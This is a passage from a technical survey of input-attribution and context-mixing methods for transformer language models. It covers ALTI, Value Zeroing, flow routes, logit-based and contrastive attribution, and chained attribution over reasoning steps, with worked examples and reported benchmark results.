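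Kobayashi and colleagues used this measure to explain a finding by Clark and colleagues about BERT, the encoder-only model. Many of BERT's heads attend strongly to the separator, a marker that ends each passage, but changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. On 992 text sequences from Wikipedia, the rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The heads multiplied their largest weights by some of their shortest vectors, so the products were small.

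In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between vector length and frequency rank), while attention weights were almost uncorrelated with frequency rank (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their transformed vectors, without giving them lower attention weights.

For most tokens the correction is modest. Within a typical head, the length of the transformed vectors varied by about 22% around its average. The measure matters most for attention sinks and similar tokens, where raw attention maps are also most misleading. Its weakness is that it ignores direction, so two tokens with long vectors pointing in opposite directions both score highly even though the vectors cancel.

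### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, took direction into account. Their method, ALTI (aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions), starts from a later version of Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis that covers the residual connection and the normalisation step. Apart from constant terms, the vector $y_i$ that leaves the attention block at position $i$ is a sum of one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each position $j$. The residual belongs to $T_i(x_i)$, the position's own term. ALTI scores each term by how close it lies to the whole sum:

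$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\bigr)}$$

The subscript 1 means that distances are sums of absolute differences. Euclidean length squares each coordinate, so the few unusually large coordinates that transformers tend to have would dominate it.

In the following example with two coordinates, the model has read "Anna lost her", and the output at "her" is (4, 1).

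| Position | Vector contributed | Euclidean length | Share by length | Distance to output | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her (with residual) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.80 |
| lost | (2, 3) | 3.61 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Anna | (−1, −3) | 3.16 | 0.32 | 9 | 0.00 |

By length, the three positions contribute about equally. ALTI gives "Anna" a score of zero because its vector points away from the output, even though removing "Anna" would change the output from (4, 1) to (5, 4). Removing a term from a sum changes the sum by exactly that term, so a vector's length measures how far the output would move without it. ALTI measures how much each vector resembles the output, so it cannot record that a token had an effect opposing the output.

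ALTI multiplies the tables of shares from all layers to get scores for the input tokens, as rollout does with attention weights. Rollout assigns a fixed weight of one half to the residual connection, but ALTI doesn't need to because its shares already include the residual's contribution.

Neither measure is obviously right in principle, so the argument for ALTI depends on experiments. Ferrando and colleagues ran theirs on encoder models that classify reviews or choose between a singular and a plural verb. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when the top-scoring tokens are removed, for several cut-offs up to the top 50%. Sufficiency is the average fall when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better. The results below are for BERT.

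| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDB comp. | IMDB suff. | Verb number comp. | Verb number suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| Vector length with rollout | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.273 | 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

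Methods that measure the vectors perform better than those that assume each input's share, and scoring a vector by its closeness to the output works much better than scoring it by its length. A variant of ALTI that used Euclidean distance did nearly as well as the standard version on BERT, so most of the gain comes from comparing each vector with the output rather than from the choice of distance metric.

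Ferrando and colleagues also trained ten BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's scores agreed across the ten models more than gradient-based scores did, and they present this as robustness. This is weak evidence in ALTI's favour, because a method that highlighted the same words whatever the model did would agree perfectly.

### Source against prefix, and hallucinated translations

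In the same year, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues extended ALTI to encoder-decoder translation models as ALTI+. It applies the closeness measure to both the decoder heads that read the generated prefix and those that read the encoder's vectors, then traces the encoder's vectors back to the source words. For example, if a decoder vector is 70% prefix and 30% encoder vector, and that encoder vector is 60% "her" and 40% "job", then "her" receives 0.18, "job" receives 0.12 and the prefix keeps 0.70.

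Adding up the source words' scores gives the source's total share in each output token. This share is useful for detecting hallucinated translations, which are fluent but have little to do with the source text. When a model stops drawing on the source and continues from its own prefix, the source share should be unusually low. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) cites work on hallucination detection by Dale and colleagues and by Guerreiro and colleagues as evidence that ALTI is effective in practice.

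However, detection is not a strict test of the scores, because it uses only one total per sentence, and that total can be right even if the scores are divided wrongly among the source words. A low source share for a single token doesn't prove an error, since a model can predict "hand" after "on the other" without using the source. A high share doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, because a model can rely heavily on the source and still translate it wrongly.

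### Value Zeroing

ALTI stops at the attention block, so it misses whatever the feed-forward block does afterwards. That block can't bring in new tokens, but it can amplify or erase what attention has just delivered. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included it by running a small experiment inside each layer. Their method, Value Zeroing, has five steps:

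1. Run the model normally and save the vectors that enter and leave each layer.
2. In one layer, set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head. Leave all queries and keys alone, so the attention weights don't change.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward block.
4. Take the cosine distance between the new and the original output vector at each position $i$. This is the score of token $j$ for position $i$.
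5. Repeat for every token and layer, scale the scores at each position to sum to 1, and multiply the layers together as in rollout.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a position's output is (4, 3) and zeroing the value vector of "lost" changes it to (3, 4), the distance is 0.04. If zeroing the value vector of "Anna" changes it to (0, 5), the distance is 0.4, so "Anna" scores ten times as high. Unlike ALTI, this measure also gives a positive score to a token whose contribution opposed the output's final direction.

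Some authors class Value Zeroing as a perturbation method. Mohebbi and colleagues themselves place it in the tradition of explaining by removal, but distinguish it from methods that remove the token from the input. Removing a token changes the queries and keys, so the model redistributes its attention and mixes the context differently. Value Zeroing keeps the original attention pattern and removes only the token's content. It still takes about as much computation as a perturbation method, because recomputing every layer once per token is roughly equivalent to $n$ extra forward passes for a text of $n$ tokens.

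The original tests used masked language models, which are encoders trained to fill in a missing word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the model must choose between "do" and "does", and only the word "pictures" determines which is correct. Mohebbi and colleagues collected 4,276 sentences with a single such cue word and used half of them for testing. BERT filled the gap correctly 96% of the time before further training on the task and 99% afterward.

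The first test measured how much of the score at the gap went to the cue word. Raw attention did worse than random scores, vector length did much better, and Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share than the other context-mixing measures did.

The second test was whether the scores identify the layers where the information arrives. For each layer, a separate classifier predicted from the vector at the gap whether the cue was singular or plural. Across layers, classifier performance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the cue's Value Zeroing score, compared with 0.52 for vector length and −0.96 for gradient×input. BERT has only 12 layers, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.52 is weak evidence that Value Zeroing does better than vector length.

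Mohebbi and colleagues take the negative figure as a sign that gradients are unreliable for studying single layers. But the gradients may be accurate. Once the vector at the gap contains the grammatical number of "pictures", the prediction no longer depends on the vector at "pictures", and a gradient taken in a late layer should reflect that.

The third test came closest to measuring faithfulness. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out each input token and recorded how far the probability of the right word dropped. The rank correlation between these drops and Value Zeroing scores was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for the further trained one. For ALTI the correlations were 0.17 and 0.19, and for raw attention they were slightly below zero. Value Zeroing had the highest correlations, but they were still weak. ALTI had looked much stronger in its creators' own tests, so neither paper settles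 the ranking of these methods.

### Information Flow Routes

The methods above produce one score per token. Ferrando and Voita use ALTI's closeness measure to represent the whole computation as a graph. The nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and the edges are the operations that connect them: attention heads, feed-forward blocks and residual connections. The algorithm starts at the last layer's vector at the final position. It computes how much each incoming edge contributed, keeps the edges above a threshold (0.04 in one example), and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. The remaining edges are the information flow routes.

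Activation patching, the usual way to find the important parts of a network, replaces an internal vector with one from a contrasting prompt and runs the model again. It needs carefully matched prompts and many runs, whereas a flow-route map needs one forward pass and works for any text. On one standard task with 50 examples, the flow-route method took 5 seconds, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

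That task uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the routes largely consisted of the heads that patching had already identified. They also included several heads that are active on almost any text, such as those that attend to the previous token. Ferrando and Voita filtered out these general-purpose heads by comparing the routes with those for prompts containing three different names.

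*The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both techniques to study multilingual models, describes the same trade-off. Flow routes don't need matched prompts, but they tend to return larger circuits with more generic components.

### How a vector forms and why a word wins

Vector length, ALTI, Value Zeroing and Information Flow Routes would, like rollout, give the same scores for *zijn* as for *haar*. These methods describe how the model built the vector at the final position, and a token can supply a large part of that vector without making one word more likely than the other. Ferrando and colleagues list this among ALTI's limitations.

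The best reply is to measure contributions in logits. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a logit is a sum. Let $u_w$ be the column for word $w$ in the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. Leaving out constant terms and treating the last normalisation as part of that matrix,

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_{\ell} o^{\ell} \cdot u_w + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} T^{\ell}(x_j^{\ell-1}) \cdot u_w + x^0 \cdot u_w$$

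Here $o^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$, $T^{\ell}(x_j^{\ell-1})$ is the vector that attention adds from position $j$ in that layer, and $x^0$ is the last token's original vector. Each term in the double sum is one position's contribution, positive or negative, to one word's logit.

The vectors at those positions are already mixtures, so the method, ALTI-Logit, uses ALTI to divide each contribution among the input tokens. In one example, the predicted word is "time", and attention adds 10 logits from the second position and 4 from the third. According to ALTI, "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the vector at the third, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. The final score is the sum of these results across all layers.

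Subtracting the score for one word from the score for another addresses the ambiguity in the Dutch translation. The score of "her" for *zijn* minus its score for *haar* would show whether attention carried evidence from "her" that favoured the wrong pronoun or the right one.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should decide the next one. They used six decoder-only models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. ALTI-Logit ranked the deciding word higher than gradient norms, gradient×input and token removal did. A simpler version that skips the tracing step did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the deciding word was far from the predicted word.

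Ranking the grammatically relevant word highly is evidence of faithfulness only if the model used that word. In GPT-2 XL, the word tended to contribute less when the model preferred the ungrammatical option, which supports the assumption that the model depends on it.

A comparison on German-to-English translation shows what each refinement added. Ferrando and colleagues matched every English word to the German word with the highest score and compared these matches with human ones for 508 sentence pairs. The numbers are error rates in per cent for each method's best layer. M2M is the multilingual model family behind the Dutch example.

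| Score | Model trained on German and English | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Length of the weighted vector | 41.4 | – |
| Distance from the attention block's output | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Contribution to the word's logit | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Each step reduces the error, and the last, which adds the word itself, reduces it considerably. The test compares scores with human judgement, so it measures plausibility. Still, M2M's attention weights matched the wrong word almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with the model's competent translations.

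ALTI-Logit computes how much each feed-forward block adds to a word's logit but doesn't trace that amount back to input tokens, so the token scores cover only part of the logit. The missing part can be important. For prompts such as "William described this", Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward neuron that responds to "this" or "that" and raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". The score for "this" doesn't include the neuron's contribution.

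Ferrando and Voita's maps of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 support the same conclusion. Feed-forward blocks generally contributed more than single attention heads, partly because the method doesn't divide the blocks any further, and the block in the last layer was especially important. Value Zeroing thus covers the feed-forward blocks that ALTI-Logit leaves out, but unlike ALTI-Logit, it doesn't cover the choice of word.

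### A 2026 comparison on Llama 3.1

Most of this evidence comes from encoders or small, old decoders. A more recent paper, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), compares eight existing ways of scoring input tokens with its own method, LTP, and with random scores. Its main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a decoder-only model from 2024.

LTP accounts for both the word being predicted and the feed-forward blocks. It starts with the direction in vector space that raises the target word's logit and passes it backwards through the network, treating normalisation factors and the slopes of activation functions as fixed. In each attention head, half of the signal goes through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. A token's score is the dot product of its original vector with the direction that reaches that vector.

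Jantsch and colleagues take LTP's softmax rule from AttnLRP, which is covered in the section on relevance propagation. With these default weights, LTP's other formulas also match AttnLRP's equal split and frozen ratios. They did not test AttnLRP itself, so their comparison can't show what LTP adds to that kind of relevance propagation, and the LTP results are best read as further evidence for it.

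The three datasets are Known 1000 (factual statements to complete), SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and IMDb (short film reviews to classify). In the disruption test, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the vectors of the top-scoring tokens with zeros and tracked the probability of the correct next token. In the recovery test, they zeroed the vectors of all the other tokens instead. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher is better.

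| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
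| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

DePass, by Hong and colleagues, splits the model's internal vectors into separate contributions and carries them forward with attention weights and activations frozen. It did well on two datasets but very badly on film reviews.

LTP ranked first on all three. Its lead was small on SQuAD, where the answer is in one short span and averaging the attention weights from the final position worked almost as well. Its lead was much larger on the film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

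Information Flow Routes did surprisingly poorly. On two of the datasets it did worse than random scores, so the tokens it ranked highest were less useful than arbitrary ones. Its not using the target word can't fully explain this, because the attention averages don't use it either and did far better. Rollout, the other method here that traces information back through the layers without a target, was also weak. The tracing itself may be the problem on decoders, where credit tends to accumulate on early tokens.

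Ranking tokens may be an unfair test of flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita designed mainly to map components. But when Jantsch and colleagues also ranked attention heads and neurons, flow routes scored 34.4 on the factual prompts, compared with 123.5 for LTP and 7.8 for random scores.

Jantsch and colleagues proposed one of the methods they compared, ran each experiment once, and left out ALTI, ALTI-Logit and Value Zeroing, so a single method represents the value-based family. The claim that LTP is consistently the most faithful method doesn't hold for all their other models. On Llama 2, averaged attention beat it on film reviews by 31.9 to 26.3, and on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DePass beat it on factual prompts by 20.5 to 15.8. The researchers also acknowledge that zeroed vectors can be out-of-distribution inputs. They checked LTP against activation patching, and the two largely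 agreed on which attention heads mattered most in a name-completion task, but this check didn't cover input tokens.

In a side experiment on the film reviews, Jantsch and colleagues varied how much of each head's signal went through the values and how much through the queries and keys. The total was 6.8 with only the queries and keys, 28.4 with only the values, and 38.3 with an equal mix. The equal mix scored 30.2 in the main comparison, so these figures are comparable only with one another. Most of the useful signal came from what the tokens passed on, as expected from the value-based argument, but a method that used only the values would have missed some of it.

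## Which prediction and which part of the context a score explains

Benchmarks like the one by Jantsch and colleagues rank attribution methods on a single scale, which makes sense only if all the methods estimate the same thing, and often they don't. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French as *Le chien est noir*. One heat map for *noir* highlights "black", and another highlights *Le chien est*, the words the model has just written. Both maps can be accurate, because "black" determines the meaning of *noir*, while the French words indicate that an adjective comes next and that it should be masculine.

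Nguyen uses this example to argue that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst states which question it answers. Both maps come from applying integrated gradients to the same model and translation.

### The attribution contract

Nguyen calls the statement of the question an attribution contract. It specifies five things:

- the score, such as the logit, log probability or probability of a token
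- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest
- the output to explain, which can be one token or a longer span
- the generation process, for example writing from left to right or, in a diffusion language model, refining a whole sequence over many steps
- which features are eligible to receive attribution

In the map that highlights *Le chien est*, any token in the prompt or the prefix can receive a nonzero score, while in the map that highlights "black", only prompt tokens can. The model still receives the prefix as input, but the baseline for each prefix token is its own real vector, so the token doesn't change along the path and its score is exactly zero. A third map explains all four French words at once by adding up their log probabilities, and it also scores only the prompt.

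Nguyen warns against the self-attribution fallacy, which is to read scores on the generated prefix as if they explained the role of the prompt. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution falls on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source document. A confusing sentence in the document could still have caused the error, because preceding words usually help to predict the next one and so could score highly either way. An analyst who concludes that the document played no part may therefore change the way the model generates text when the document is what needs fixing.

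Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions and answers of at most 16 tokens. When every token could receive attribution, 29% went to the model's own words, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to the formatting tokens of the chat template. Much of that 36% went to the attention sink at the start.

When Nguyen made the prefix ineligible, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. An analyst using integrated gradients therefore can't answer the question about the prompt by hiding the prefix's scores in a finished map. Hiding them would work with plain gradients, because each token's gradient is computed at the real input regardless of which tokens are eligible.

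The choice of score changes the ranking about as much. The logit of *noir* depends on *noir* alone, but its probability also depends on the competing words. An input word that raised every logit by the same amount would get a positive attribution for the logit and zero for the probability. In Nguyen's tests, the rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability.

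The last figure is surprising because the gradient of a probability is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by the probability. At a single input, this multiplies every token's score by the same number and doesn't change the tokens' ranking. Integrated gradients, however, sums gradients from many points along a path. The probability is different at each point, so the scores for the probability and the log probability weight the points differently.

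An attribution can also hold a decision inside the model fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. The router can switch blocks along the path of integrated gradients, which changes the output abruptly in a way the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. It fell to 17% when Nguyen kept the blocks that the router had chosen for the real input. The rankings still beat random ones in deletion tests for 91% of the target tokens, and the size of the gap was a poor predictor of how well a ranking did.

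All these figures come from one attribution method and very short answers. In a long answer the prefix would presumably take more than 29%.

### Contrastive targets

Even for a single token there are several things to explain. Why did the model write an adjective, why a masculine one, and why "black" rather than "white"? An ordinary score mixes the answers together. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate them by asking why the model predicted one word, $y_t$, instead of a named alternative, $y_f$, which they call the foil. The contrastive target is the difference between the two logits:

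$$\Delta(x) = q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$$

Any method that can explain a logit can explain this difference. Yin and Neubig adapted three:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \Delta(x) \rVert_1, \qquad \nabla_{x_i} \Delta(x) \cdot x_i, \qquad \Delta(x) - \Delta(x_{\neg i})$$

The three methods are gradient norm, gradient×input and erasure. In erasure, $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with the vector of token $i$ set to zero. For gradient×input and erasure, a contrastive score is the token's score for the predicted word minus its score for the foil.

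One of their test sentences is "Many teenagers were helping themselves", with "herself" as the ungrammatical foil. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Score for | Many | teenagers | were | helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| themselves | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| herself | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| themselves instead of herself | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

"Helping" has the highest ordinary score because it makes any reflexive pronoun likely. Since this applies to both pronouns, its contribution cancels in the contrastive scores, which are highest for "teenagers", the plural noun that determines the choice between them.

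Yin and Neubig tested this on 12 kinds of sentence pair from BLiMP, a collection of pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, which differs by one word, is not. A rule picked out the word that should determine which sentence is grammatical. The table shows how highly each method ranked that word for GPT-2, on a scale where 1 means it always came first. "GI" stands for gradient×input.

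| Example | Random | GI | Contrastive GI | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping themselves/herself | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse/mice | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| This person shouldn't criticize this upset child/children | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

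Contrast usually helps, especially when the deciding word is further from the prediction. The third row is an exception, mainly because of how ordinary gradient×input behaves. Yin and Neubig found that gradient×input usually gives its highest score to the word just before the prediction, which in "this mouse" is the deciding word. When an adjective separates the deciding word from the prediction, as in "this upset child", the method drops from 0.98 to 0.35, below random. Contrastive erasure also did worse than random on "this mouse" with GPT-2, though it did better than ordinary erasure with GPT-Neo, a similar model.

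These results measure plausibility, since they rest on the assumption that the models use the words that grammarians would. Yin and Neubig also ran a user study, in which ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient×input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The gain from contrast was at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.050). Where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, participants with contrastive explanations were right only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

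Participants' opinion of the explanations improved much more than their accuracy did. They called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

The evidence that contrastive explanations help people is thin. A better argument for them is that "why this word instead of that one?" is a narrower question, which leaves less room for a score to mean several things at once. The answer still depends on the foil. When the model predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", the explanation points to "dog" if the foil is "crying" and to "stop" if the foil is "walking".

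### Finding the words that depend on the context

Contrastive targets need someone to choose a word to explain and a foil to set against it. That is easy in a test sentence and hard in a page of generated text, where most words have no interesting alternative. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, automate both choices with a method called PECoRe:

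1. Let the model translate a sentence with the preceding sentences as context. Then withhold the context, feed the model the same translation, and compare its predictions at each token. Mark the tokens where the predictions changed most.
2. For each marked token, use as the foil the word that the model would have chosen without the context. Attribute the difference to the context tokens and keep those with the highest scores.

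The measure of change that worked best overall was the KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary:

$$D = \sum_{w} p_{\text{ctx}}(w)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(w)}{p_{\text{no-ctx}}(w)}$$

If the context raises the probability of the feminine pronoun *elles* ("they") from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of the masculine *ils* from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.83. The divergence is 0 if the context doesn't change the probabilities.

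In one example, an English sentence says that a mob of market women forced the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. The model correctly translated "they" as *ils* when it saw only the second sentence, but wrote *elles* when it saw both, an error PECoRe traced to the market women. Few people would have thought to test for another error, in which the model translated a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a kick-off time of 10:00.

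Sarti and colleagues compared PECoRe with human annotations on 650 English–French translations. They also tried marking the tokens for which the context received a large share of the total gradient, but this worked poorly. A heat map can therefore show a lot of attribution across a context that made no difference to the word the model chose.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the same two steps to systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Their method, MIRAGE, finds the answer tokens that depend on the documents, and scores each document token $c_j$ by the gradient norm of a contrastive target:

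$$a_j = \lVert \nabla_{c_j} \bigl( p(y) - p(y_{\text{no-ctx}}) \bigr) \rVert_2$$

Both probabilities come from the run with the documents present. MIRAGE keeps the top-scoring tokens and cites the documents that contain them. A norm has no sign, so the method could also cite a document that made the answer less likely.

Qi and colleagues compared these citations with human labels of whether each document supports the answer, for 1,144 answers by a small question-answering model in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the labels 83.4% of the time when it kept the top 5% of tokens, and 86.7% when its threshold was set using 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text implies another reached 68.0% on the original languages and 84.2% on machine translations.

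MIRAGE did well without a second large model. But the rival method matched the labels almost as often, even though it doesn't examine the internals of the model that wrote the answer and so can't detect which documents that model used. High agreement with the labels is therefore evidence that the citations are plausible, but very little evidence that they are faithful. Qi and colleagues say that they don't intend the comparison to establish which method is most faithful.

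The two kinds of citation also differ by design. If the model would have given the same answer from memory, MIRAGE should cite nothing, even when a document plainly supports the answer and a reader who wants to check the facts would prefer to see it cited.

### When the prompt acts through earlier sentences

PECoRe and MIRAGE withhold the context but keep the words the model has already generated. The map that points from *noir* to "black" was computed the same way. All of them can miss the context's influence on a prediction when it passes through those words. Similarly, ContextCite can miss the source of a man's age when the model calculates it from a birth year it has already written.

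This problem is much larger in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. By the final sentence, the model may be relying almost entirely on the steps it has already written.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, handle it by chaining. Their method, CAGE, starts with any ordinary attribution method and scores every generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to 1. If $A_{t,i}$ is the scaled score of sentence $i$ for generated sentence $t$, the total influence of prompt sentence $p$ is

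$$c_t(p) = A_{t,p} + \sum_{i<t} A_{t,i}\, c_i(p)$$

where the sum runs over the earlier generated sentences. The first term is direct influence, and the second is influence that came through the model's own text.

Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Suppose also that the first step draws equally on the first two facts, while the second draws 0.6 on the first step and 0.4 on the third fact. Without chaining, the third fact is the only one that gets credit for the answer. Chaining passes the first step's 0.6 back to the first two facts, so each gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the third keeps 0.4.

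This is attention rollout applied to sentences instead of layers, and it inherits some of its weaknesses. It assumes that influence multiplies along a path. Scaling also makes every sentence distribute a total of 1 across earlier sentences, whether it depended heavily on them or would have appeared anyway, like "Let's work through this." Walker and Ewetz defend the scaling by arguing that, without it, scores grow out of control along the chain and negative ones flip signs. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation.

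Their main test deletes prompt sentences in order of score, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the original output's probability, where lower is better. They compared five base methods with and without chaining, on two 8-billion-parameter models (Llama 3 and Qwen 3), two datasets and two scoring formulas, with 500 examples per dataset. The MorehopQA dataset has questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the Facts dataset asks the model to list some of the facts in its prompt. Chaining improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The results for Qwen under one formula are typical.

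| Base method | MorehopQA, unchained | MorehopQA, chained | Facts, unchained | Facts, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Sentence removal | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

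The 40 wins in 40 comparisons are not independent, because the comparisons share prompts, models and base methods, and the two formulas measure nearly the same thing. Some of the wins are also tiny. With chaining, context length probing, which also removes sentences but tracks the model's whole prediction, improved on Facts only from 0.185 to 0.184, and the paper reports no test of whether such differences exceed chance. The count shows that chaining rarely hurts and often helps a given base method, but not that it beats other kinds of method, since Walker and Ewetz left out ContextCite and AT2. The base method can also matter more than the chaining, as chained integrated gradients still did worse on MorehopQA than plain sentence removal.

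Nguyen's rule for deletion tests is to change only the eligible features and measure the same score that the method explained. The description of CAGE's test doesn't specify whether the probability is that of the explained sentences or of the whole response. If it is that of the whole response, the test evaluates the unchained scores on a target they weren't computed for. If it is that of the explained sentences alone, with the reasoning left in place, the test measures only direct influence, and it isn't obvious why adding indirect influence should help.

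A second test used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. It measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly equal shares of the attribution, and chaining scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. With ReAGent on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, chaining raised the proportion from 0.20 to 0.46. The test assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally, so it mostly tests plausibility.

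*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies the links between reasoning steps without chaining them. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each piece of the prompt and each reasoning step in turn, and records how the log probability of every later step changes. This takes one run per removal. In deletion tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT did better than asking a language model to rank the steps, and in all but one case better than the closest existing method, which compares whole probability distributions. The test again favors the method, because AttriCoT directly measures the effects of deletion.

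The tables suggest that a model relies heavily on the prompt in its first reasoning steps, less as it builds on its own work, and more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues think the model is returning to the question to check its answer, but they haven't yet confirmed this.

The AttriCoT paper also distinguishes its question from the one other researchers ask by resampling. Both methods delete a step, but AttriCoT then measures how likely the original continuation still is, while resampling lets the model write a new one. If the model works out the missing step again and reaches the same answer, resampling shows that the step hardly mattered, while AttriCoT may show that the next sentence depended on it heavily. AttriCoT's question is the natural one for someone reading a particular chain of reasoning, but the wrong one for someone asking whether the answer would have changed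 without the step.

### What makes two attributions comparable

Even "removing" a word needs a definition. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, neither delete the word nor blank it out. They average over every token $v$ that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. The score of prompt token $i$ for a response $r$ is

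$$\log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_v p(r \mid x_{i \to v})\; p(v \mid x_{\neg i})}$$

where $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ at position $i$, and $x_{\neg i}$ here means the prompt with that position unknown. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 with the original word and 0 with any other. If the rest of the prompt gives the original word a probability of 0.2, the score is log(0.9/0.18), or 1.6. If the rest of the prompt makes the word almost certain, at 0.95, the score is only 0.05. Deleting the word might ruin the response in both cases. The low score is correct for a reader who wants to know what information the word added, and misleading for one who wants to know whether the word can go.

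Nguyen's five items don't cover this choice. They also don't cover the difference between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, which can share a contract and still give two redundant sentences 0 each or ½ each. A full specification for the Dutch pronoun might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target, with any foil | logit of *zijn* minus logit of *haar* |
| Eligible features | the English words and the Dutch prefix |
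| What stays fixed | nothing inside the model |
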